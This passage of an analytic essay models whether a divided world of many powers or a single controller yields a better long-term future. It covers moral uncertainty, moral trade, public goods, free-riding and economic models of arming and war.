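All of this assumes that the evaluator knows which standard to apply. Many people are unsure, and a world with many value systems might seem like the obvious way to hedge. The usual proposal for handling this doubt is to maximise expected value across moral theories, which means scoring each option by every theory, weighting each score by the probability that the theory is correct, and adding up the results.

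With linear values, this method gives no reason to hedge. Suppose the evaluator gives one theory a 60% chance of being correct and a rival theory 40%, and resources that serve one are worthless according to the other. A world that devotes all its resources to the first theory has an expected value of 0.6. A world that divides them 60/40 has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the theories were equally likely, every division would have the same expected value, 0.5.

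With square-root returns, hedging does raise expected value. The best division gives 69% of the resources to the first theory and has an expected value of 0.72, so conflict could destroy 17% of that value before a singleton devoted to the first theory did equally well. The benefit comes from diminishing returns, as it did for an evaluator without doubts.

The result can also depend on how the evaluator compares the two theories' scales. With four equal powers and an evaluator who is 90% confident in square-root returns and 10% in linear ones, the break-even conflict loss is 47% if both scales run from 0 to 1. But far more may be at stake if the linear theory is correct, because each of billions of galaxies would then add its full value. If the linear scale is a thousand times larger, the break-even loss falls to 0.9%, so a theory the evaluator considers unlikely almost completely determines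 the answer.

Philosophers call this fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, illustrate it with someone who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer but spends nearly all their time and money helping insects, because about 10¹⁹ of them are alive. They explore an alternative that treats moral theories as parties to a negotiation. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, discusses a similar approach, in which each theory's representative receives a share of a person's resources proportional to how likely the person thinks the theory is to be true.

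Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the Nash bargaining solution. For each option, they measure how much better it is, by each theory's standard, than a baseline called the disagreement point. They raise each gain to the power of that theory's probability, multiply the results, and select the option with the highest product. In the 60/40 example, if the disagreement point gives both theories nothing, the best division gives 60% of the resources to the first theory and 40% to the second. Giving everything to the first would leave the second with no gain, so the product would be zero.

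The rule depends only on what each theory can expect on average, so it isn't quite an argument for a divided world. A weighted coin that gives everything to the first theory with 60% probability, and otherwise to the second, produces the same averages as the division and therefore the same product. Under the rule, a peaceful division is better than a singleton whose values are known in advance, but only as good as a fair lottery for sole control. If conflict destroys any of the divided resources, the lottery is better, as it was for a linear evaluator with no doubts.

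Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a weakness. They describe a donor who is unsure whether to fund poverty or animal welfare work and feels drawn to splitting the money. They doubt that most people with this preference would be equally happy to toss a weighted coin and give everything to the cause it picks. They suggest that either the donor's values aren't linear or splitting isn't better.

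The disagreement point causes another problem. In a negotiation between people, it is what each side gets if the talks fail. Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so somebody has to choose it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates without settling on any of them:

- the worst available result by each theory's standard;
- a lottery that picks each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to the evaluator's confidence in that theory;
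- a fixed outside baseline, such as doing nothing.

The first two lead to a 60/40 division in this example. An outside baseline can change the division considerably. If doing nothing would already give the less likely theory 0.3 and the other theory nothing, the rule would give the less likely theory 58% of the resources, because it would still have 0.3 if bargaining failed.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a related idea, a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This belief encourages them to make deals even with small minorities. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so the parliament never chooses an option that almost nobody supports.

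So if the delegates make no deal, they face a lottery for sole control. If their values are linear in resources and there are no gains from trade, no division of the resources can give both sides more than they expect from the lottery, so they have no reason to make a deal. If all the delegates vote for their own theory's favourite, the first theory wins 60 to 40 and takes everything.

The parliament does favour a shared future if both sides prefer it to the lottery. Suppose the evaluator is 70% confident in the first theory, and some shared future scores 0.75 by that theory and 0.35 by the other. The delegates expect 0.7 and 0.3 from the lottery, so both sides would vote for the shared future. Maximising expected value would still give everything to the first theory, because that has an expected value of 0.7, compared with 0.63 for the shared future. An evaluator who finds the parliament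 more reasonable has a case for breadth, but only if some shared future is better than simply dividing the resources.

The results of both bargaining methods also depend on which decisions the evaluator considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who is equally confident in two theories and faces two choices. One has high stakes under the first theory and low stakes under the second, and the other has the reverse. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the result is worth 0 on average under either theory. If she considers them together, she can follow each theory on the choice where it has the higher stakes, which is worth 9 under both. Newberry and Ord find the same problem in their parliament, and add that it can vote for A over B, B over C and C over A.

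Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected value is better than bargaining, and that the best reason to disagree is the worry about fanaticism. The lesson from Jenny also applies to deciding who should control the future. Someone who treats control of the Earth and control of the distant galaxies as separate questions might toss a coin for each. If they considered both questions together, they might find that the Earth matters most under one theory and the galaxies under the other, and give each theory control of what it values most.

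## What do trade and shared goals add to a divided world?

The overlap model left out deliberate trade, in which powers with different values each get more of what they care about most. Adding one number to the model is enough to include it.

Suppose the powers have linear values and equal resources, and each would have the same chance of becoming the singleton. Without trade, the divided world at peace is worth the same as this lottery for sole control. If trade multiplies the divided world's value by h, the break-even conflict loss is

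c* = 1 − 1/h.

If trade makes everyone 10% better off, conflict would have to destroy 9% of the divided world's value for the lottery to be equally good. If trade doubles everyone's value, conflict would have to destroy half.

### Deals between people who disagree

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible only because the parties' moral views differ. In its first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to poverty charities. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important, so both think the deal makes the world better.

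In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights campaign, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control campaign. Since the gifts would roughly cancel out, they agree to send all the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support. Both can gain from this deal even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each would then consider the two political gifts worth a net $500 to their own side, so they would prefer sending $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own campaign.

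In the break-even model, Victoria and Paul's deal raises h. Rebecca and Christopher's deal saves money they would have spent fighting each other, so it lowers the conflict loss c. An evaluator who also includes that saving in h counts it twice and makes the divided world look better than it is.

A trade can include a lottery. Ord imagines two people who would achieve much more by working together on one project, although each would rather work alone than join the other's project. Suppose that working alone is worth 1 to each of them, and that a joint project is worth 2.4 to its owner and 0.8 to the other person. Tossing a coin to choose the project is then worth 1.6 to each on average, so both should agree to it. For the same reason, a lottery for sole control could appeal to every power if a unified civilisation got much more out of its resources than a divided one.

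According to Ord, the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, and inspections or money held in escrow can help with this. But she also needs to believe that he wouldn't have stopped without the trade, which Paul himself may not know. Ord thinks contract law can't help with this second problem.

Organised moral trade is still rare. Around the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let thousands of people offer to swap votes with voters in other states. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to cancel Republican and Democratic donations against each other and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any such trades. Forethought expects superintelligence to make contracts much more reliable and bargaining much easier. This should help powers check that others keep their promises, but it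 is less clear how it would help them learn what those others would have done without a deal.

### Why linear views may have little to trade

Two powers can also gain by using the same resources to serve both their goals. In an example from Forethought, one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, and they agree to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. This society is a hybrid good, one that satisfies two value systems at once.

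Suppose two equal powers each place no value on what the other would do alone. Each gets 0.5 from its own half of the resources. If each considers the hybrid 60% as good as its own best use of the resources, devoting everything to the hybrid gives each of them 0.6, so h is 1.2 and the break-even conflict loss is 17%. A hybrid that is 80% as good raises the break-even loss to 38%. Neither power can get more than the value of a future devoted entirely to its own goals, so two linear powers can at most double their value, and c* is at most 50%.

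A hybrid adds less if each power already values the other's use of resources. With a value overlap of 0.5, a peaceful division is worth 0.75 to each power. A perfect hybrid would raise this by only a third, so the break-even loss is 25%.

With more powers, each could in principle gain more, because each would start with a smaller share. But a hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that was nearly ideal under a hundred value systems at once, and Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) expresses doubt that one would usually exist.

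Even doubling looks optimistic for linear views. Trade is easiest when people want different things, and Forethought gives examples that could still matter to a very advanced civilisation. Some groups might want nearby resources while others don't care about distance, some might want results soon while others are happy to wait, and some might be more willing to bid for a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Powers that care equally about all times and want as many resources as possible have fewer differences to trade on. They can still look for hybrid uses of matter, but if each has a very specific idea of the best use, a compromise is unlikely to be much better for them than working separately.

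People with similar values can have less to gain from trading with each other than people with different values. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, since no act of worship serves both gods.

Forethought thinks the same bargaining procedure could produce quite different results depending on when people use it. People who bargain while they are still fairly poor might be satisfied with the goods they need most and leave the rest to others. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods, and their remaining desires may be linear in resources.

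### A few altruists among many easygoing people

Trade can achieve far more if most people don't care about distant galaxies, as in the toy model from Forethought's work on moral diversity. The full model has three kinds of powerholder:

- bodhisattvas, who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings;
- rivals, who also have linear values but want the same resources for incompatible purposes, such as making copies of themselves;
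- easygoers, who might be content with a flourishing Milky Way and don't much mind what happens elsewhere.

The bodhisattvas are the people with the right values, so the future is again worth the fraction of the distant galaxies that they buy.

Let p be the proportion of bodhisattvas in the population and q the proportion of rivals, and choose N powerholders at random. The chance that none of them wants the distant galaxies is (1 − p − q)^N. If at least one does, each person who wants them is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so this is also the fraction that bodhisattvas can expect to hold. The expected value of the future is therefore

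M = (p/(p + q)) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N).

With a single powerholder, this reduces to p. So p still has its earlier meaning, the chance of a good controller, if the controller is a random member of the population. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival:

| Powerholders (N) | Expected value at peace | Break-even loss against one random ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0% |
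| 10 | 0.001 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 99.98% |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 99.98% |

The expected value levels off beyond about 10,000 powerholders, because they very likely include at least one person who wants the distant galaxies. For large N, the break-even loss approaches 1 − (p + q), the proportion of easygoers. If a tenth of people were rivals, the break-even loss would still be about 90%, even though the whole future would be worth only about 0.001.

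A guaranteed share is no longer equivalent to an equal chance of everything, as it was earlier, because trade gives bodhisattvas far more than their initial share. A lone bodhisattva among 10,000 powerholders has a one-in-10,000 chance of winning a lottery for sole control. If the resources are divided instead, the bodhisattva starts with a ten-thousandth of them but, if there are no rivals, can buy nearly all the distant galaxies from people who hardly want them. In the lottery, an easygoer almost always wins, and the distant galaxies go to waste. If nobody were an easygoer, the equivalence would hold again.

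The reader OscarD made a more general version of this point in the discussion under *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). Giving power to fewer, randomly chosen people doesn't change the average share that good people hold, but makes it more variable. This lowers expected value if having 10% of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as having 1%. Trade can make this true even if value is linear in resources, because the first few good people can buy most of what they need. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he and Moorhouse had intended.

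The very high break-even losses depend on easygoing rulers wasting what they don't want. Such a ruler could open the distant galaxies to everyone and lose almost nothing. If one in ten easygoing rulers did so, and the wider population divided the galaxies as the model predicts, a single ruler would be worth about 0.05 instead of 0.0001. The break-even loss against 10,000 powerholders would then fall to 88%, or to 42% if half of easygoing rulers did so.

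The proportions of bodhisattvas and rivals are also very uncertain. Forethought guesses that between 0.1% and 50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect on their values in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those start with the right intuitions. Multiplying these gives between one bodhisattva in a million people and one in four. Forethought thinks rivals may be about as common, since they also have to care about distant places and times. If each group were a quarter of the population, the break-even loss could not exceed 50%.

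Real powerholders are also unlikely to be random members of the population. The members of a small group that seized power together might all come from one laboratory or government and think similarly, so a hundred of them might add little more diversity than one. The formula also omits people who would destroy value for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

Finally, the bodhisattvas need permission to buy what they want. Forethought points out that a majority could ban things it doesn't value but a minority values highly. Its example is that most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelics, which a minority values greatly.

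### Goals that everyone shares a little

Nearly everyone might want distant galaxies, each for their own purposes. In the same discussion, Moorhouse suggested that more powerholders might increase the gains from trade even for linear values, but said he hadn't thought it through. Forethought later worked out one way this could happen, based on what it calls moral public goods, which many people want to exist for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to pay for alone.

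Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that he benefited from the relief of poverty whether he or somebody else paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to contribute if everyone else did, but unwilling to pay as much without that assurance.

In Forethought's opening example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with a good that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, so without a deal everyone makes simulations. If they all switch to the shared good, each person gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards.

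To see how many people such a deal needs, let m be the weight a person puts on the shared good compared with their private good. If N people each contribute a dollar, each person gives up a dollar of private spending and gets N dollars of shared spending, which they value at mN. The deal is worthwhile if mN is at least 1, or

N ≥ 1/m.

This deal is worth h = mN times as much as a fair lottery for sole control, so the break-even loss is 1 − 1/(mN). In the example, h is 1,000 and the break-even loss is 99.9%, far above the 50% limit for two linear powers sharing a hybrid good. Each person would still score the resulting future at only 0.001, because they would most like all million galaxies to contain copies of themselves.

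Forethought's more detailed example has 10 billion people with a total wealth of $100 trillion. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is that person's spending on basics such as food and shelter, y is their spending on simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
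| One person with all the wealth | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The footnotes to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* explain these amounts. After a person has spent $x on basics, another dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to their utility, which falls to 0.025 at $400. Beyond that, a dollar is better spent on simulations, and the shared good is never the best purchase. The single owner therefore stops buying basics at $400, and so does each of the 10 billion people, who have $10,000 each.

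When people coordinate, each person who contributes a dollar to shared spending knows that every other person contributes a dollar too. Together they spend $10 billion, which adds 0.05 to each person's utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations. People therefore buy no simulations, and they stop buying basics at $100 because another dollar of basics would add less than 0.05.

Under the same function, a fair lottery for all the wealth is worth about 250 to each person if the losers get nothing. An uncoordinated division is worth 260, so conflict could destroy only 4% of its value before the lottery was equally good. A coordinated division is worth 505, which raises the break-even loss to 50%. Coordination adds much less here than in the example with a million galaxies because the deal needs at least 5 billion people to be worthwhile, and there are only twice that many.

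An evaluator who cares only about the shared good would consider the first two rows of the table equally worthless and the third nearly ideal. But other evaluators might dislike what people agree to fund. Forethought gives two examples, excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which it considers harmful, and vast nature reserves in space, which it considers worthless. Spending the money on themselves would have produced at least some positive value. Forethought doubts that this problem outweighs the benefits, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

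People might also coordinate on something narrower than the most widely shared good. Suppose a nationalist values a dollar of national benefit at 0.01 and a dollar of the universal good at 0.0001. A deal in which a billion fellow nationalists each gave a dollar to their nation would be worth 10 million to each of them, while a deal in which all 10 billion people each gave a dollar to the universal good would be worth only 1 million. The nationalists would therefore fund their own nation, which an outside evaluator might value little.

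### When a dictator funds shared goals better

Under the linear preferences in these examples, neither a dictator nor an uncoordinated crowd funds any of the shared good. If private spending has diminishing returns, a dictator can fund more of it than the crowd does, because one person runs out of valuable private uses for money sooner than a crowd and has more left for other things. An appendix to Forethought's analysis shows that if private and shared spending both have diminishing returns of a standard form, an uncoordinated crowd spends less on the shared good than a dictator does, and a coordinated crowd spends more than either.

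A simple case uses square roots. Let each person's utility be √x + k√g, where x is their private spending, g is total spending on the shared good and k measures how much they care about it. A dictator balances the two when the last dollar spent on each adds the same utility:

1/(2√x) = k/(2√g), so g = k²x.

Each of N uncoordinated people follows the same rule, but their total private spending is Nx, so the ratio of shared to private spending falls from k² to k²/N. If they coordinate, each dollar a person contributes brings N dollars of shared spending, so g = k²N²x and the ratio rises to k²N. With k = 1 and 100 people, a dictator spends 50% of all resources on the shared good, an uncoordinated crowd spends 1% and a coordinated crowd spends 99%.

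An evaluator who cares only about the shared good, with linear returns, should therefore prefer the dictator to the uncoordinated crowd even if the crowd never fights. The same evaluator should prefer the dictator to the coordinated crowd only if conflict losses exceed about 50%. The powerless people in this example care so much about the shared good that they would also prefer the dictator to the uncoordinated crowd. If k were 0.1, the dictator would still fund more of the shared good than the uncoordinated crowd, but the crowd would prefer its own division to a fair lottery for dictatorship unless conflict destroyed 80% of the division's value.

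For some preferences, a dictator would spend more on a shared good than even a coordinated crowd would. Forethought describes people who each want one unit of private goods and no more. Suppose 100 of them have 1,000 units in total, and each values their own first unit more than even a coordinated deal to fund the shared good. They would spend 100 units on themselves and 900 on the shared good. A dictator with the same preferences would keep one unit and spend 999 on the shared good, although the other 99 people would get nothing. With a million units, both would spend more than 99.9% on the shared good, so the dictator's advantage hardly matters in a very rich civilisation.

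The distribution of power may also make no difference. Some people may give a fixed fraction of their resources to shared goods, regardless of how much good each dollar does. Forethought notes that people today rarely give much more when they learn a charity is more effective than they thought. If everyone behaved like this, coordination wouldn't change how much they gave, and a dictator would give the same fraction as a crowd. For an evaluator who cared only about the shared good, the break-even conflict loss would be zero.

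The behaviour of very rich people gives some support to this possibility. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth but give away about $50 billion, or 6%. It treats this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more altruistic. But no billionaire today has an enforceable deal in which billions of other people match every dollar, so we can't infer much about how people would respond to one.

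### Getting everyone to pay

Even people who would all gain from a deal have a reason not to contribute, which is known as the free-rider problem. In the example with a million galaxies, each person would most like to keep making copies of themselves while everyone else funds the shared good. Forethought thinks governments handle this problem best, through taxation, but a divided world may have no government with power over everyone. Social pressure can help, though probably only in communities of hundreds or thousands of people.

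The obvious voluntary solution is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone to sign, one stubborn or mistaken person can block it. If it requires only 90%, each person can hope the others will reach the threshold without them.

Forethought models a contract among 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their private good. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1, and the deal is worth $9 to each person, including those who didn't sign. A person's signature changes the outcome only if exactly 899 others sign, in which case the signer gains $8 after paying. If 900 or more others sign, the signer pays $1 for a contract that would have succeeded anyway. In one equilibrium, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only 33% of the time. In another, nobody signs.

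The contract still gives each of these 1,000 people about 3.7 on average, compared with 1 from a fair lottery for all the money. The break-even conflict loss is therefore about 73%, whereas it would be 90% if contributions were compulsory.

If 100 million people each valued the shared good 0.001% as much as their private good, the contract would be worth $900 to each person for a payment of $1, but it would succeed only 0.001% of the time. The break-even loss would be about 1%, compared with 99.9% if everyone had to pay. How much conflict a divided world can tolerate therefore depends on whether its members can collect the contributions, and the size of the possible gains is a poor guide to it.

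Forethought examined several other mechanisms without finding a reliable one. Paying signatories a small sum if the contract fails doesn't remove the temptation to let others pay. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but somebody has to provide the matching money. Forethought has spent less time on arrangements with several rounds, where people can see who contributed earlier, and says one of them might work.

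Advanced technology might make the problem worse if it let people change their own values. Someone who expected a deal to fund a shared good could stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Others would still fund it, as the person had originally wanted. But everyone would have this incentive, so the deal could collapse. The organisers could respond by promising to include in the deal everyone who had ever cared about the good, but people might then race to change their values before the organisers made that promise.

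Evidential cooperation in large worlds is a proposal that would remove the incentive to free-ride. The universe, or a larger multiverse, may contain huge numbers of agents who reason in similar ways but can never interact. If one of them funds the shared good, that is evidence that the others do too, and likewise if it keeps its money. An agent who treats this evidence as a reason for action has a strong incentive to contribute, provided that many more of these agents share its general goals than its private ones.

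This incentive applies to a world dictator as much as to anyone else, because the other contributors need not be on Earth. Forethought notes that the incentive depends on the agents' decision theories and on how closely they think their choices match. A dictator who found the reasoning convincing might fund shared goods generously, which would remove much of the advantage that these goods give a divided world.

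## How large could the loss to conflict be?

The break-even losses worked out so far range from below zero to almost 100%. To use them, an evaluator needs a rough estimate of the actual loss to conflict. Economists and political scientists have studied this loss for states, and their work suggests dividing it into what the powers spend on arms and what their wars destroy.

Suppose the powers put a fraction A of their resources into arms, war breaks out with probability r, and a war destroys a fraction D of everything else. For an evaluator with linear values,

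c = A + (1 − A)rD.

If arms take 10% of resources and there is a 20% chance of a war that destroys half of what remains, then c = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.19, or 19%.

### Why rational powers would ever fight

War wastes resources, so both sides would be better off agreeing to the same final outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what prevents such agreements. In his example, two sides are dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has a 50% chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each. Both would do better under any division that gives each more than $30, and fighting wastes $40 of the $100.

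More generally, suppose one side would win everything with probability v, and the war would cause losses of k₁ to that side and k₂ to its opponent, as fractions of the prize. If both have linear values, they would rather accept any deal that gives the first side a share between v − k₁ and v + k₂ than fight. This range is as wide as their combined losses, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Risk aversion widens the range further.

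Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational states still miss these deals. In the first, each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If both sides are sure they would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Two rational sides with the same information would agree on the odds, so each must know something the other doesn't, such as its military plans or its people's willingness to endure a long war. Telling each other may not resolve the disagreement, because a weak side gains by pretending to be strong.

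In the second, both sides want a deal, but one would later have a reason to break it. Powell (2006) traces several problems of this kind to large, rapid shifts in power. A declining state may fight now because it can't trust a rising rival to keep its promises once the rival is stronger. The same can happen when striking first brings a big advantage, or when the disputed territory itself affects future bargaining, as the Golan Heights did in the 1967 war. An AI project that doubled its capability every few months would create a much faster shift than states are used to.

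Fearon is less convinced that some prizes are impossible to divide. Two princes can't sit on one throne at once, but they could in principle alternate, pay each other off or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Powers could even draw lots for sole control of the future, though the losers would then have to hand over their weapons, which brings back the problem of broken promises.

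A long future can make this problem worse. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's *Economics of Conflict* (2006) describes two equal powers that compete over resources in two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner eliminates the loser and doesn't need to arm in the second. If they settle, both must arm again. When the powers care equally about both periods and weapons are as decisive as the model allows, they prefer war if it would destroy less than 20% of the resources. If they cared only about the first period, any destruction would make them settle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas expect a longer time horizon to make war even more attractive.

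A war of this kind ends with a single controller. The divided world then becomes a lottery for sole control in which the war destroys some of the prize. For a linear evaluator, this is worse than the same lottery without the war.

### Arms that nobody uses

Most of the cost of conflict may come from preparing for wars that never happen. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's main model, two powers each divide their resources between arms and useful production, and their arms determine how they share what they produce. If the powers buy amounts G₁ and G₂ of arms, the first power's share is

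G₁ᵐ/(G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ).

This formula has the same form as the one Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention, with arms in place of total resources. The exponent m measures how decisive arms are. A side with twice as many arms as its rival gets 54% of the output if m is 0.25, and 67% if m is 1.

Total disarmament isn't stable in this model, because a power could take everything with a single gun if nobody else had weapons. Each power therefore keeps adding arms until the extra share it gains from one more unit is worth only as much as the production it gives up.

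Garfinkel and Skaperdas solve this for two powers, and the same steps work for n equal powers. Give each power one unit of resources, and suppose each spends G of it on arms. A little more spending raises a power's share at a rate of m(n − 1)/(n²G). Total output is n(1 − G), so the gain is m(n − 1)(1 − G)/(nG) per unit of spending. The cost is the power's share of the lost output, 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives m(n − 1)(1 − G) = G, so the fraction of resources that goes into arms is

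c = m(n − 1)/(1 + m(n − 1)).

| Number of equal powers | m = 0.1 | m = 0.25 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 29% | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 47% | 69% | 90% |

These losses occur even without war. They rise with the number of powers because a power with a smaller share has more to take from others and bears less of the loss when total output falls.

For a linear evaluator, any of these losses makes a fair lottery for sole control better than division. With square-root values, which have diminishing returns, the break-even losses of resources for two, four and ten powers were 50%, 75% and 90%, the same as the losses to arming when m is 1. Each of the n powers then ends up with 1/n² of the original resources, and the square root of that is 1/n, the same as its expected value from the lottery. An evaluator with square-root values should therefore be indifferent at m = 1 and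 prefer the divided world if arms are any less decisive. The powers arm just as heavily under square-root values, because the choice that gives a power the most resources also gives it the largest square root.

How the powers negotiate also matters. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that if two powers divide their output according to each side's chance of winning a war, they arm as much as they would for the war itself. If they instead split the savings from avoiding war equally, they spend a smaller fraction on arms:

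A = m(1 − D)/(1 + m(1 − D)).

At m = 1, they spend 33% on arms if war would destroy half the output, but only 9% if it would destroy nine tenths. The balance of arms has less influence on the deal when a war would leave little to win.

More destructive weapons could therefore reduce the total loss, unless war is likely to start by accident. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accidental war, which the powers ignore when deciding how much to arm. The total loss is 37% if war would destroy half of output and 17% if it would destroy nine tenths. The less destructive weapons lead to a smaller loss only if the chance of accidental war is above 50%. This comparison assumes linear values, and someone who mainly wants humanity to survive might judge it very differently.

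The number of powers in the formula should be the number of groups that arm against each other. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that conflict tends to be less severe when individuals form stable groups, even though the members then compete over what the group wins. At m = 0.25, ten separate powers lose 69% of their resources to arming, but they would lose 20% if they formed two equal blocs with no infighting.

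If one of two powers starts with 60% of the resources and the other with 40%, both still spend the same amount on arms and receive equal shares of the output. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has relatively more to gain from taking than from producing, so it devotes a larger share of its resources to arms. At m = 1, the two powers still lose half of the total, as equal powers do.

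Being good at production can even be a disadvantage. At m = 1, a power that is four times as productive as its rival gets only a third of the output, because it gives up more output for every unit it puts into arms. The power share w therefore also depends on arming. An evaluator whose allies are better at production than at fighting should expect them to control less of the future than their economic strength suggests.

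The largest uncertainty is the value of m. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how arms translate into victory, and future weapons could be much more or less decisive than today's.

These figures also assume that powers can seize everything their rivals produce. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War*, assume instead that a fraction κ of output is secure from seizure. Two equal powers at m = 1 then spend (1 − κ)/2 of their resources on arms, so securing 90% of output reduces the loss from 50% to 5%.

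However, better defences could make war more likely even while reducing spending on arms. Garfinkel and Syropoulos model powers that choose between war and peace before they arm, where war damages the loser's contested goods more than the winner's. If war isn't too destructive overall, a richer power may prefer it, partly because its rival would arm less for war than under a settlement. Greater security strengthens this preference.

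### When rivals share some of the same values

The original overlap model used the same conflict loss for bitter enemies and near-allies. In the contest model, the loss falls as the value overlap θ rises, because a power that likes much of what its rival would do has less reason to arm against it.

Take two equal powers at m = 1, each with one unit of resources. If a power receives a share x of the total output, that output is worth θ + (1 − θ)x per unit to it. When both spend G on arms, a little more spending raises x at a rate of 1/(4G), and total output is 2(1 − G), so the gain is (1 − θ)(1 − G)/(2G). The cost is the value of a unit of lost output, (1 + θ)/2. Setting these equal gives

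c = (1 − θ)/2.

A value overlap of 0.5 therefore reduces arming as much as making half of all output secure.

Substituting this loss into the earlier threshold, with w = 0.5, gives the required chance of a good controller:

p* = (1 − θ)/4.

A fair lottery between the two powers and a peaceful division are each worth (1 + θ)/2. Arming destroys a fraction (1 − θ)/2 of the division's value, so the lottery is worth (1 − θ²)/4 more than an armed division.

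| Overlap θ | Loss to arming | Chance of a good controller needed | Advantage of a fair lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.05 |

As overlap rises, the evaluator can accept a lower chance of a good controller but gains less from replacing the division with a fair lottery. At θ = 0.9, the choice between division and lottery hardly matters.

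With five powers and conflict losses fixed at 10%, the earlier model implied that an evaluator should accept any controller once the overlap θ passed 0.64. With two equal powers at m = 1 and losses that come from arming, no such threshold exists below θ = 1. A bad controller is worth θ, while the divided world after arming is worth (1 + θ)²/4, which is higher unless θ is 1. Powers that agree on almost everything barely arm, so a single controller would prevent little waste.

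With more than two powers, the answer can change. Repeating the derivation for n powers gives

c = m(n − 1)(1 − θ)/(1 + (n − 1)θ + m(n − 1)(1 − θ)).

With five powers, m = 1 and θ = 0.5, arming takes 40% of resources. This lowers the value of the divided world from 0.6 to 0.36, so even a bad controller, worth 0.5, is better. A bad controller is better than these five powers whenever θ is between about 0.06 and 1. A bad controller can beat a divided world only if m(n − 1) is greater than 1, that is, if powers with no values in common would spend more than half of their resources on arms.

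If arms are less decisive, some overlap in values greatly reduces the loss when there are many powers. At m = 0.25, the loss approaches 100% as the number of powers grows if they share no values, but it never exceeds 20% if θ is 0.5.

People with similar outlooks can still have a low value overlap. In Forethought's model of moral diversity, a bodhisattva and a rival might both want to fill distant galaxies with flourishing minds, but disagree so much about which minds flourish that each considers the other's galaxies almost worthless. A bodhisattva has less in common with an easygoer, but an easygoer has little reason to arm for galaxies they don't want. To estimate θ, the evaluator needs to ask what each power would build with its resources and how much of that the others would value.

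### Destroyers

So far, every power has wanted to preserve the resources it was competing for. Forethought also considers destroyers, who would ruin the future for everyone. If each of N powerholders independently has a chance d of being a destroyer, and a single destroyer is enough to reduce the value of the future to zero, then

c = 1 − (1 − d)^N.

People could cause great destruction without wanting it for its own sake. Some might value expanding through space as fast as possible and start a race that wastes most of the resources. Others might be reckless enough to risk vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state that would destroy everything it reached. Someone might also threaten to trigger vacuum decay unless others made concessions.

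Forethought's "wild guess" is that d lies between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, with equal probability for each factor of ten. The last column of the table shows the average loss over this range.

| Powerholders (N) | d = 1 in 10,000 | d = 1 in 1 million | d = 1 in 100 million | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 63% | 1% | 56% |
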